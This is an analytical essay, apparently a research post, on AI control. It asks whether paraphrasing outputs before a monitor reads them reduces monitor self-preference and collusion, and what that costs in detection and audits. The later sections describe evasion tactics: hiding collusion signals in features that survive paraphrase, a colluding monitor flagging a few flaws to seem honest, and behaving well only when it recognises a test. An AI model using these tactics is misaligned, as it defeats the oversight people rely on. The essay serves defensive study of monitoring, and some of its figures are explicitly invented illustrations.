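Rewriting can raise a monitor's detection rate by preventing collusion, but it can also lower the rate by damaging the text. Comparing the monitor's results before and after a rewrite shows only the sum of the two effects. To separate them, experimenters can also test the same monitor on work by a model it is not expected to collude with.

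Few experiments measure both the collusion prevented and the accuracy lost. The closest ones study self-preference, and in one of them a two-word change reduced the bias while a much more thorough rewrite increased it.

### Four detection rates

In a hypothetical experiment, a monitor reads flawed outputs from its own model and from an unrelated one, first in their original form and then rewritten. The experimenter sets the thresholds so that the false positive rate is always 5%.

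| Author of the flawed work | Original | Rewritten | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The monitor's own model | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Another model | 70% | 57% | −13 points |
| Gap | 30 points | 2 points | −28 points |

The monitor has no reason to be lenient towards the other model, so the 13-point fall in the second row is the *reading loss*, the detection lost because the rewritten text is harder to judge. The formula for deleted details gave the same fall earlier. The gap between the rows measures how lenient the monitor is towards its own model. Rewriting removes 28 points of leniency but loses 13 points in reading, so detection on the model's own work rises by 15 points.

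A developer who tested only the case in the first row would see that gain and might be satisfied, without learning that a gentler rewrite could gain more. If they tested only the case in the second row, they would conclude that rewriting is harmful.

The calculation assumes that the two models' flaws are equally hard to find and that rewriting damages both models' work equally. Even then, the gap can shrink without the monitor becoming any less lenient. A rewrite that deleted everything would close the gap by lowering both detection rates to 5%. One that deleted a fifth of the decisive details and left the leniency unchanged would lower the rates to 33% and 57%, shrinking the gap from 30 points to 24.

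An experimenter can correct for this by dividing the gap by the detection rate on the other model's work minus the false positive rate. The result is 30/65, or 46%, on the originals and 24/52, also 46%, after the rewrite that only deletes details. After the rewrite in the table, it is 2/52, or 4%, so most of the leniency really has gone.

Khullar and colleagues made a similar comparison, but they changed the prompt instead of using a rewrite. When the prompt made a code patch look like the monitor's own earlier work, the monitor's area under the ROC curve was 0.99 for patches by another model but 0.92 for patches it had actually written. A developer who tested the monitor only on other models' patches would not have seen the lower score.

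### Testing the same outputs twice

Whether a 13-point reading cost could be chance depends on how the experimenter collects the data. Suppose the monitor reads 200 flawed outputs by the other model in both versions, with these results:

| | Caught in the rewrite | Missed in the rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caught in the original | 100 | 40 |
| Missed in the original | 14 | 46 |

The monitor catches 140 flaws (70%) in the originals and 114 (57%) in the rewrites. Its verdict changes for 54 outputs, with 40 flaws caught only in the original and 14 only in the rewrite. If rewriting made no difference to detection, each of the 54 would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 experiments. This calculation is called *McNemar's test*.

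The 95% margin of error is also smaller than it would be with separate groups. If b outputs are caught only in the original and c only in the rewrite, out of n in total, the margin is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here gives a loss of 13 points, plus or minus 7. If the monitor had instead read 200 originals and the rewrites of 200 different outputs, the margin would be about 9 points. To bring it down to 7, the experimenter would need about 360 outputs in each group, or 720 flawed outputs in place of 200. Separate groups need more because one group may happen to contain easier flaws, which can't happen when the monitor reads both versions of every output.

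Comparisons between the two models don't allow this, since they write different outputs. With 200 flawed outputs from each model, and about as many changed verdicts on outputs from the monitor's own model, the 28-point fall in the gap would have a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

### Two swapped words

Mahbub and Feng come closest to making this comparison, but with pairs of answers instead of single outputs. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average around 4,200 words. Five language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V3, each chose an option and gave a reason. The same models then acted as judges. A judge received the passage, the question and two answers, one of them correct, and picked the better one. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers discarded the pair if its verdict changed.

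Self-preference does harm when a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one, which corresponds to a monitor missing a flaw in its own model's work. A judge rejecting its own correct answer corresponds to a false alarm.

The three larger models were more accurate overall but had the most trouble judging their own wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave the better answer in 66% of its pairs and picked its own answer in 73%. When the researchers separately asked judges which answer they had written, judges tended to claim the same wrong answers that they preferred (a correlation of 0.63). The correlation alone doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. The preference could come first, since *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) reports that models decide which text they wrote partly by which one they think is better.

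Changing the text is a stronger test. Mahbub and Feng had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replace two words of the judge's reason with synonyms, avoiding words that also appeared in the question. Judges then recognised their own answers less often and rejected more of their own mistakes. The same happened with four further judges:

| Judge | Own mistakes rejected, original | Own mistakes rejected, two words swapped | Own answers recognised, original | Own answers recognised, two words swapped |
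| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The gains are real but small, and three of the four judges still preferred their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Recognition may not explain all of the gains, because Mistral-Small improved the most even though it hardly ever recognised its own answers.

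To check that the swap hadn't just made the answers worse, Mahbub and Feng showed the same pairs, with and without the swapped words, to judges that had written neither answer. Every judge changed its preferences much more when the altered answer was its own. This control changes the judge but keeps the text the same, so the difference can't come from one author's mistakes being easier to find. However, it measures how far preferences moved, not how many points of accuracy are lost by reading the altered text. The researchers also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their altered versions and found no detectable difference in quality.

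When the researchers also swapped words in answers that the judge had got right, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by as much as 5.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. But it fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3. That judge had become better at rejecting its own mistakes, so it must also have rejected more of its own correct answers. It was right in about twice as many pairs as it was wrong, so each point lost on its correct answers cancels about two points gained on its mistakes. The swap may have made DeepSeek-V3 more likely to reject its own answers, right or wrong, much as a lower threshold makes a monitor flag more outputs, harmful or not.

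### Restyled code

The same researchers tried a heavier change on short Python programs from the MBPP+ collection. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B each judged only pairs in which their own program was wrong and a competitor's was right. Another model rewrote the judges' programs in a different idiom but left the comments unchanged. The researchers discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output no longer matched the original's.

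Llama-3.1-70B rejected more of its own mistakes against three of six competitors and as many as before against the other three. Llama-3.3-70B rejected more of its own against five. Its largest gain was against GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the share of mistakes it rejected rose from 23% to 55%.

Some of these groups are tiny. One more correct verdict out of six would produce the rise from 67% to 83% against Llama-3.2. The gains also didn't always come with less recognition. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3.3-70B recognised its own code about 14% of the time both before and after restyling.

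The choice of pairs matters more, because the judge's own program was always the wrong one, so any change that made that program look worse would have counted as an improvement. The test can't distinguish reduced self-preference from damage to the code without pairs in which the judge's program was right, or judges that had written neither program.

### When the judge does the paraphrasing

Mahbub and Feng expected that if swapping two words reduced self-preference, removing every difference in style would reduce it further. They had each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer so that both answers would sound like the judge.

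Judges became better at identifying their own answers, and they chose their own wrong answers more often than they had without rewriting. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to judges recognising and preferring answers by content as well as style. When the styles match, a judge can still compare the content, and it picks the answer it agrees with. If the judge has already got the question wrong, that answer is usually its own.

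To see how style and content compete, the researchers paired the judge's chosen option with the competitor's reasoning and the competitor's option with the judge's. The three stronger models became more willing to choose the competitor's correct option when it came with their own reasoning, so style did influence them. The two weaker models became less accurate.

Damage to the text may also have contributed. The judge rewrote only the competitor's answer, which was the correct one. If the paraphrase left out part of a sound argument, or changed it to fit what the judge already believed, the correct answer would have been less convincing to any reader. Mahbub and Feng don't describe a third-party control for this rewrite, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Either way, the stronger rewrite was less effective than swapping two words, and it probably reduced accuracy more.

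Another experiment suggests that thorough rewriting can work, and that the problem was who did the rewriting. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style. They measured self-preference as how much more often a judge picked its own answers than a panel of other models did. It fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for Llama-3.1-8B with the attractive style, and from 8.4 points to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the humorous one.

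These drops may overstate the benefit. If rewriting makes the answers harder to tell apart, the judge and the panel will both choose more randomly, and the difference between them will shrink even if the judge is as biased as before. Chen and colleagues checked that a language model represented the answers similarly before and after rewriting, but this check could easily miss a single changed number. They didn't measure how much the rewriting reduced accuracy.

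Shared beliefs can also make a monitor miss flaws. Suppose the model that wrote the payments code used `> 10000` because it misread "10,000 or more", and a monitor based on the same model misreads the phrase in the same way. The monitor passes the flaw even though it hasn't recognised the code as its own model's work. This failure still lowers its detection rate on its own model's work relative to other work, so it adds to the gap in the four-cell comparison, but rewording the code won't correct the misreading.

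### How much of the bias is real?

A judge that answers a question wrongly may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this accounts for most of the self-preference in earlier experiments, including Mahbub and Feng's.

Their control keeps the question and the correct answer but replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The remaining self-preference is the difference between two probabilities:

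P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

Here are some of their results. The middle column follows by subtraction from the figures they report.

| Judge and task | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QuALITY | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QuALITY | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 points |
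| Llama-4-Scout, QuALITY | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MBPP+ | 37.8% | 31.3% | +6.5 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MBPP+ | 38.7% | 29.7% | +9.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

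The 10.4% is an average that includes judges that favoured their own mistakes less than other models' mistakes. More of the bias remains in judges that do have it. On general-knowledge questions, over a third of Llama-3.3-70B's original figure remained. The results also fit Mahbub and Feng's better than they appear to from the average alone. The two small judges that show no bias on QuALITY are the ones in which Mahbub and Feng had found no harmful self-preference. Llama-4-Scout, the only one of their three larger judges in the retest, still shows some bias, as do both judges from their code test.

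Another model's wrong answer might be wrong in a different and more obvious way, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated part of the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were broadly similar but noisier. This version also removes much of the effect of shared belief, since the judge should agree equally with both answers. The researchers don't give separate figures for rewritten answers, so this control doesn't show how much of the remaining bias swapping two words would remove.

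The size of the remaining gap can determine whether rewriting helps at all. Suppose that in the four-cell example, the other model's flaws came from easier tasks, and that on matched tasks the monitor catches only 43% of them. The real gap is then 3 points, a tenth of the measured 30. A rewrite that removed all of the leniency would raise detection on the model's own work from 40% to 43%, but if it also deleted a fifth of the decisive details, detection would fall to about 35%.

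### Many authors and many judges

An experimenter can also keep the answer fixed and change the judge instead of the author. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this with medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and seven of the eight did so even without a scoring guide. Telling the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect. The answer's quality can't explain the difference, because all the judges ranked the same answer, but shared belief could, since a judge may prefer the kinds of evidence it tends to cite.

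A full grid, in which every model judges every model's work, controls for both the author and the judge. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an earlier experiment of this kind. Five models had each described products, research papers and films, and the same five had then chosen between these descriptions and ones written by people. He models the share of choices that judge j makes in favour of author i as

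y = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ (if i = j) + error

where μ is a constant, aᵢ is how appealing author i's text is to everyone, and bⱼ is how much judge j likes model-written text in general. The last term, γ, is what remains when a model judges itself. It equals the average of the five self-judging cells minus the average of the other twenty.

Over all three subjects, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment would probably have detected a γ above about 3.4 points. But all five models shared a preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, which they chose 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. The author runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares that the question bears on its business. The newest of the five models dates from 2024.

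*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) also reports no clear effect, in a task closer to reviewing work. Four models accepted corrections to their own drafts about as readily as a model that hadn't written the drafts, although the test couldn't exclude a bias of up to about 13 points. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias concentrated in outputs that the judge recognised as its own, most clearly in coding tasks. I read these results as evidence that the bias is usually small, varies a lot between models and tasks, and is strongest in some of the more capable judges.

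A preference that the models share would also distort the four-cell comparison. If a monitor is lenient towards all model-written work, it misses flaws in the other model's work as well as in its own model's, and the gap between the two doesn't include that leniency. Adding flawed work by people to the test would help reveal it.

The grid has a further use in planning an experiment. In Żatuchin's data, some pairs of author and judge got on better or worse than the model predicts for no evident reason, and more trials with the same pair don't average this out. The standard error of γ is

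√[(σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1)]

where σ is the size of these quirks, p the typical share, n the number of trials per pair and k the number of models. With five models and 200 trials per pair, an experiment has a 66% chance of detecting a γ of 5 points. Raising the trials to 3,000 per pair lifts this to 85%. Using eight models with the original 200 trials lifts it to 86%, and takes 12,800 trials instead of 75,000.

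An experiment on rewriting could fill in the grid twice, once with originals and once with rewrites. If the cells hold detection rates, γ would normally be negative, because a lenient monitor catches fewer of its own model's flaws. The change in γ would measure how much rewriting reduces leniency, and the drop in the average of the cells where a model judges another's work would measure the accuracy lost. With only one monitor and two authors, the quirks of a single monitor-author pair could be mistaken for either effect.

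### Deliberate collusion may behave differently

Self-preference is an unplanned bias, whereas a monitor and an author that deliberately colluded to let sabotage through could both adapt to the rewriting. Khullar and colleagues say that the bias they studied probably has different causes from collusion by scheming models, and that failures that look like collusion may not be strong evidence of scheming.

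Rewriting might work less well against deliberate collusion. An author that expects to be paraphrased can put its signal in features that paraphrasing doesn't change, such as the order of steps, the choice of algorithm or a file name. Five of the six codes that researchers planted in loan summaries survived an aggressive paraphrase, and swapping two words would disturb such a signal even less.

Rewriting might also work better against collusion than against a judge that favours answers because it agrees with their content, since a faithful rewrite keeps that content. A colluding monitor might understand that the code is flawed and depend entirely on a cue to know when to pass it. If the cue was an unusual phrase and a rewriter replaces it, the monitor no longer has a signal to pass the code.

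A monitor could collude without any cue about who wrote the work, by passing every subtle flaw that looks deliberate on the assumption that the author is probably an ally. Its detection rate would be low on both models' work, so the gap between the two rates would be close to zero, and rewriting would lower its accuracy without preventing the collusion. To notice this, a developer would need to compare the monitor with another reader on the same flaws, such as a person or a weaker model they trust.

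Most of these experiments ask a judge to choose between its own answer and another, while a monitor usually scores one output at a time. A direct comparison makes it easier to notice which text is familiar, so a monitor's bias toward its own text could be weaker.

### Plotting rewrites of different strength

A rewriter's strength is adjustable, so a developer can run the four-cell comparison at several settings and plot the results. Each setting is a point, with the reading cost on the horizontal axis and the remaining gap on the vertical. Points near the lower left are best. These figures are invented, again at 5% false positives:

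| Rewrite | Detection, own model | Detection, other model | Reading cost | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 70% | 0 | 30 |
| Two words swapped | 50% | 69% | 1 | 19 |
| Light paraphrase | 58% | 66% | 4 | 8 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 55% | 57% | 13 | 2 |
| Paraphrase by the monitor itself | 38% | 60% | 10 | 22 |

A setting is *dominated* if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The monitor's own paraphrase is dominated because swapping two words loses less accuracy and leaves a smaller gap. Swapping two words is therefore the better choice however a developer weighs collusion against accuracy. The other four settings form the trade-off curve, where a smaller gap means a greater loss of accuracy. A paraphraser trained to keep important details would move the curve to the left.

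The best setting depends on what the monitor is for. The heavy paraphrase leaves the smallest gap, but with the light one the monitor catches more flaws, both in the model's own work (58% compared with 55%) and in the other model's. A developer concerned only with the leniency already measured would prefer the light paraphrase. The heavy one makes sense mainly as a precaution against collusion that the test didn't provoke.

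To compare rewrites, Mahbub and Feng divided how far a rewrite shifted judges' preferences when the altered answer was their own by how far it shifted them when they had written neither answer. They used this ratio to compare swapping two words with swapping four, adding spelling errors and using an existing tool for hiding authorship. A high ratio suggests that a rewrite mostly affects self-preference and does little other damage, but it doesn't show how much bias is left. In the table, swapping two words removes 11 points of the gap per point of reading accuracy lost, compared with 5.5 for the light paraphrase and about 2 for the heavy one. However, swapping two words leaves 19 of the gap's 30 points in place.

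A random mix of two settings can beat a third, even if no single setting beats that third one on both measures. Suppose a medium paraphrase lowers accuracy by 9 points and leaves a gap of 7. No setting in the table beats it on both measures, but a developer who lightly paraphrased a random four-ninths of outputs and heavily paraphrased the rest would also lose 9 points, and the gap would average 4.7. On the plot, these mixtures lie on the straight line between the light and heavy settings, and the medium paraphrase lies above that line.

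The number of words changed is a poor way to order the settings, as the experiments on code found for the number of lines. Ordering them by measured accuracy loss is safer, but each point on the curve has a margin of error. With 200 flawed outputs per author, a gap of 19 can't be distinguished from a gap of 22. If a developer tries many settings and keeps the one with the best result, that result is probably partly luck, so they should measure the chosen setting again on outputs they didn't use to choose it.

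## What does lost detection cost in safety and usefulness?

When a rewrite lowers detection, a developer can keep the number of audits fixed and miss more flaws, or lower the threshold and have people read more sound work. The illustrative monitor catches 70% of flaws at a 5% false positive rate. A rewrite that deletes a fifth of the decisive details raises the share it misses from 30% to 43%. Lowering the threshold to catch 70% again would more than double the audits of sound work. Rewriting can still be worthwhile if the monitor would otherwise collude often enough.

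The *safety-usefulness frontier* is the best safety obtainable for a given amount of auditing, delay or lost work. If people audit every flagged output and recognise every flaw they read, the ROC curve is the part of the frontier that covers audits. The calculations below use invented rates for illustration, and developers should redo them with rates measured on their own monitors.

### The same audits, more missed flaws

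In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) treat the audit budget as a limit and look for the monitor and threshold that detect the most harm within it, as evaluations of control protocols often do. With a budget for auditing 5% of sound work, the formula for deleted details gave a detection rate of 57% after rewriting.

An author that wants to do serious damage may need several flaws to get through, and a single catch could expose it. If it plants three flaws in separate outputs and the monitor's chances of catching them are independent, all three escape with probability

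- 0.30³ = 2.7% when the monitor reads originals
- 0.43³ = 8.0% when it reads rewrites

So a rewrite that increases the monitor's chance of missing a single flaw by less than half triples its chance of missing all three. It still catches at least one 92% of the time.

That 92% is too optimistic if the rewriter always erases the same kind of flaw. Suppose a redactor hides every number, and wrong numerical limits make up a fifth of all flaws. The average miss rate is still 43%. But the monitor now flags wrong limits only as often as it flags sound outputs, 5% of the time, so if an author plants three, all of them escape with probability 0.95³, or 86%. If a fifth of authors always use wrong limits and the rest never do, all three flaws escape in 0.2 × 86% + 0.8 × 2.7% = 19% of cases. With ten flaws each, all ten still escape in 12% of cases, compared with 0.02% if misses were independent.

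Real monitors show a similar pattern when two of them check the same action. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran language-model judges on 560 dangerous agent actions. Two of the judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. This can happen even if the judges share no special weakness, because some actions may be harder for every judge. The misses of a filter made of fixed text patterns overlapped much less with those of one of these judges. The filter and that judge both missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent, although Yang's tests could not establish that they were.

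Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the typical single miss rate. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. For the authors who specialise, ln 0.19 / ln 0.43 is about 2, so three flaws give the monitor only about two independent chances to catch one.

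### The same safety, more audits

To find how many more audits would restore the lost detection, a developer needs the whole ROC curve, and one point on it isn't enough. Signal detection theory supplies a standard model. As *Beyond detection rate* explains, each case produces some amount of evidence on a single scale, and the observer reports a signal if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Here the evidence is the monitor's score. If sound and flawed outputs both have normally distributed scores with the same spread, then

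D = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(F))

where D and F are again the detection and false positive rates, and d is the distance between the two average scores in standard deviations. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.

The calculation for a target of 70% has four steps:

1. On the originals, D = 0.70 and F = 0.05, so d = Φ⁻¹(0.70) − Φ⁻¹(0.05) = 0.524 + 1.645 = 2.169.
2. Suppose the rewrite *blurs* every flaw equally, which moves the two averages closer together. Detection at F = 0.05 is now 0.57, so d = 0.176 + 1.645 = 1.821.
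3. To detect 70% again, the developer needs F = Φ(0.524 − 1.821) = Φ(−1.297), which is 9.7%.
4. Suppose instead the rewrite deletes a fifth of the decisive details and leaves the other flaws as visible as before. Then d is still 2.169 for those flaws, and F has to satisfy 0.8 × Φ(2.169 + Φ⁻¹(F)) + 0.2 × F = 0.70. Trying different values gives F = 12.3%.

As a check on the last step, at F = 12.3% the monitor catches 84.4% of the surviving flaws and 12.3% of the deleted ones, and 0.8 × 84.4% + 0.2 × 12.3% is 70%. The same steps with other targets give these audit rates on sound work:

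| Flaws to detect | Originals | All flaws blurred | A fifth deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| 80% | 9% | 16% | 26% |
| 90% | 19% | 29% | 55% |
| 95% | 30% | 43% | 76% |

The example sets detection at a 5% audit rate to 57% for both blurring and deletion, so they do equal damage there. At high detection targets, deletion requires a much higher audit rate. Catching every flaw whose details survive would yield only 80% detection. To reach 90%, the monitor must also flag half of the flaws whose details were deleted, and because these look exactly like sound outputs, it must flag half of the sound outputs too. In general, if a share s of details survives, a detection target T above s requires an audit rate of at least (T − s)/(1 − s). Blurred flaws still score well above sound work on average, so the monitor can flag 90% of them while flagging only 29% of sound outputs.

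Psychologists model lapses of attention much like deletion. In *Modelling Visual Change Detection and Identification under Free Viewing Conditions*, an observer who isn't paying attention is no more likely to report a change when one occurs than when nothing changes. *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory* describes a variant in which partly attended items produce weaker evidence instead of none. This variant would suit a rewrite that badly damages a fifth of the details without removing them. The resulting loss of safety and usefulness would be between that of leaving those details alone and that of deleting them.

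Both effects appear in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), which used fixed rules to choose which of an agent's actions a language model would check. Compared with checking every action, the tuned rules used 69% fewer tokens and lowered detection from 81.5% to 72.8% and the false positive rate from 11.8% to 5.9%. By the normal formula, d is 2.1 for the full check and 2.2 for the selective one, so the lower detection could come just from flagging fewer runs. But the full check caught ten unsafe runs that the selective one missed, and in five of these the rules had skipped the action that revealed the problem, such as a dependency upgrade. A developer who wanted very high detection couldn't recover those five by lowering the model's threshold, unless something else in the run looked suspicious.

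The audit rates depend on the assumed shape of the score distributions. Normal distributions are the most common choice, according to *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018), but *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) notes that other shapes fit better in some fields. If the scores of flawed outputs were spread 25% more widely than those of sound ones, and detection at 5% false positives stayed the same, a 90% target would require audit rates of 24% on originals, 40% after blurring and 59% after deletion. The audit rate after deletion changes least because the 50% minimum doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions.

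### What the extra audits cost

Flaws are usually rare, so nearly all of the extra audits find nothing. Suppose agents produce 100,000 outputs a week, 100 of them flawed. With the originals, auditors catch 70 flaws and read about 5,000 sound outputs. To catch the same 70 after rewriting, they must read about 9,700 sound outputs if the rewriting blurs the flaws, or 12,300 if it deletes a fifth of the details. At ten minutes per audit, that adds nearly 800 hours of work a week in the first case and more than 1,200 in the second.

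Experiments can make false alarms look rarer than they would be in use, because so many of the cases tested contain real flaws. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the agents' runs had failed, and between 97% and 99% of a detector's flags were correct. With 63% of failures detected and 10% of successful runs wrongly flagged, only 25% of flags would be correct if one run in 20 failed, and only 6% if one in 100 did. The paper therefore recommends choosing a threshold by the number of alerts that staff can handle. The proportion of real threats can be much lower. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

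At a large company, even a 5% audit rate may be impractical. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from its own deliberate tests. Auditing 5% of just ten million sessions would mean reading 500,000. At very low audit rates, blurring reduces detection more than deletion does. Under the normal model, detection at a 1% audit rate is 44% on originals, 35% after deletion and 31% after blurring. Only the highest-scoring flaws pass this threshold, and blurring pushes many of them below it, while deletion leaves the scores of four-fifths of them unchanged.

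More audits can also make each audit worse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Careful auditors should catch far more, because they are much less hurried than someone approving a prompt in the middle of another task, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. But auditors' attention might decline in a similar way.

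Suppose auditors recognise 90% of the flaws they read when they audit 5% of sound work, but only 80% when they audit 10%. If the monitor reads the original text and flags 70% of flaws at the 5% rate, the auditors stop 0.9 × 70% = 63% of all flaws. After a blurring rewrite, the monitor can still flag 70% if the audit rate doubles to 10%, but the auditors then stop only 56%. To stop 63% again, the monitor would have to flag 79% of flaws, which would mean auditing about 15% of sound work, and that could tire the auditors further.

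Past some point, more auditing may stop fewer flaws. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer whose reliability falls by two percentage points for each review beyond a fixed capacity. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the share of dangerous actions that got through was lowest, at 42%, when the reviewer saw 64% of all actions. It rose to 57% when the reviewer saw every action. Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not measure it in people, so the simulation shows that extra auditing could let more flaws through, but not at what point that would happen.

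A flag's effect on safety also depends on whether someone is there to act on it. One of Yang's judges often escalated actions to a person instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if escalations count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure applies only where a reviewer is available and reliable.

When the monitor blocks actions itself, false positives lead to lost work instead of audits. Anthropic's auto mode lets an agent look for another route after a block, but stops it and calls for a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If false positives were independent, the chance of blocking three given sound actions in a row would be 1 in 8,000 at a 5% rate, about 1 in 1,100 at 9.7%, and about 1 in 530 at 12.3%. The true chances are probably higher, because false positives tend to cluster. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), flags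 on 5% of calls fell in 59% of episodes, compared with about 69% if the flags had been independent. Clustering concentrates the interruptions in fewer sessions.

Rewriting also takes time, so a correct flag can come too late. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first flag comes after the agent commits to something harmful and no later than the harmful action itself. In half of their prompt-injection cases, where hostile instructions reach the agent through a tool, this window lasted two messages or fewer. A rewriter that waited to process messages in batches could make the monitor miss the window. Pausing the agent during the rewrite gives the monitor time to respond but slows the work.

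### When collusion costs more than rewriting

So far the monitor has been honest. Suppose instead that, reading originals, it would collude on a share c of flawed outputs and pass all of them. It catches 70% of the rest, so its overall detection rate is 0.70 × (1 − c). If rewriting prevents all of the collusion, the rate on rewrites is 57%. Rewriting pays when

0.57 > 0.70 × (1 − c), or c > 1 − 0.57/0.70 = 18.6%

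The *break-even point* is therefore about 19% of flawed outputs. Collusion affects only flawed outputs, so the audit rate for sound outputs is 5% either way.

Some collusion may survive the rewrite. If it still affects 5% of all flawed outputs, detection on the rewrites is 0.95 × 57% = 54%, and the break-even point rises to 23%. If only 5% *of the collusion* survives, the break-even point stays at about 19%. If half of the collusion survives, the break-even point rises to 31%.

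To look less suspicious, a colluding monitor might also flag a random 5% of the flaws it recognises. The break-even point is then exactly 20%, the share of details that the rewrite deletes, because the monitor is as likely to flag a flaw it has agreed to ignore as one whose evidence the rewrite removed.

When the collusion share is below the break-even point, rewriting worsens the frontier between safety and usefulness. If collusion would affect 10% of flawed outputs, the monitor catches 63% of flaws from originals and 57% from rewrites with the same number of audits. Above the break-even point, rewriting improves the frontier. At a collusion share of 30%, the monitor catches only 49% of flaws from originals. Lowering the threshold can't raise that figure above 70%, because the monitor never flags the outputs it has colluded to pass. With rewrites, detection can still reach 90% at the heavy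 audit rates calculated above.

The break-even point changes with the audit rate:

| Audit rate on sound work | Break-even if a fifth deleted | Break-even if all blurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 19% | 19% |
| 15% | 17% | 10% |
| 30% | 14% | 5% |

A developer with few auditors needs a stronger suspicion of collusion to justify a blurring rewrite than one who can audit heavily. For some collusion shares, whether originals or blurred rewrites give better detection depends on the audit rate. If collusion would affect 15% of flawed outputs, originals are better at audit rates below about 8%, and rewrites are better above that. To detect 80% of flaws, the developer would have to audit 27% of sound work if the monitor reads originals, but only 16% if it reads rewrites.

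### Why the collusion share is hard to estimate

At the break-even point, a monitor would catch 57% of the flaws in its own model's outputs and 70% of equally difficult flaws in another model's. An experiment with 200 flawed outputs from each model could usually detect this difference, because the margin of error on it would be about nine points. The main difficulty is that the result applies only if the monitor behaves in the test as it would in real use. A monitor that recognised the test could flag every flaw it found there and collude later.

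Ordinary mistakes can also look like collusion. Yang estimated that 32% to 62% of the judges' overlapping failures came from actions that were hard for monitors in general, depending on which other monitors he used to measure difficulty and whether he counted an escalation as a catch. He warns against treating the rest as evidence of a shared mechanism. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities rise. A developer who counts such shared mistakes as collusion will overestimate both the collusion share and the benefit of rewriting.

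Past misses may also be a poor predictor of future ones, because a monitor could deliberately collude either every time or never. A developer might think there is a 5% chance that the monitor would pass all of an author's sabotage and a 95% chance that it would never collude. The average collusion share is then 5%, well below break-even, but there is still a 5% chance that the monitor would detect no sabotage when reading the originals.

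The average also treats all flaws as equally harmful. Suppose that a share p of flaws are sabotage that the monitor would pass, and that each does ten times the harm of an ordinary mistake. Rewriting then pays, in harm prevented, when

0.57 × (1 − p) + 10 × 0.57 × p > 0.70 × (1 − p)

which holds once p exceeds about 2.2%. But this assumes that the monitor catches 57% of the sabotage after rewriting. If the author knows the rewriter and plants only flaws that it erases, the monitor catches just 5% of them, and the break-even point goes back up to about 21%.

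## How can a rewrite keep the details that matter?

When a rewrite loses fewer details, rewriting is worthwhile at lower rates of collusion. In the running example, a rewrite that deletes a fifth of the decisive details is worthwhile only if the monitor would otherwise collude on more than about 19% of flawed outputs. If it deleted a twentieth of them, detection on rewrites would be 67% instead of 57%, and the threshold would fall to about 5%.

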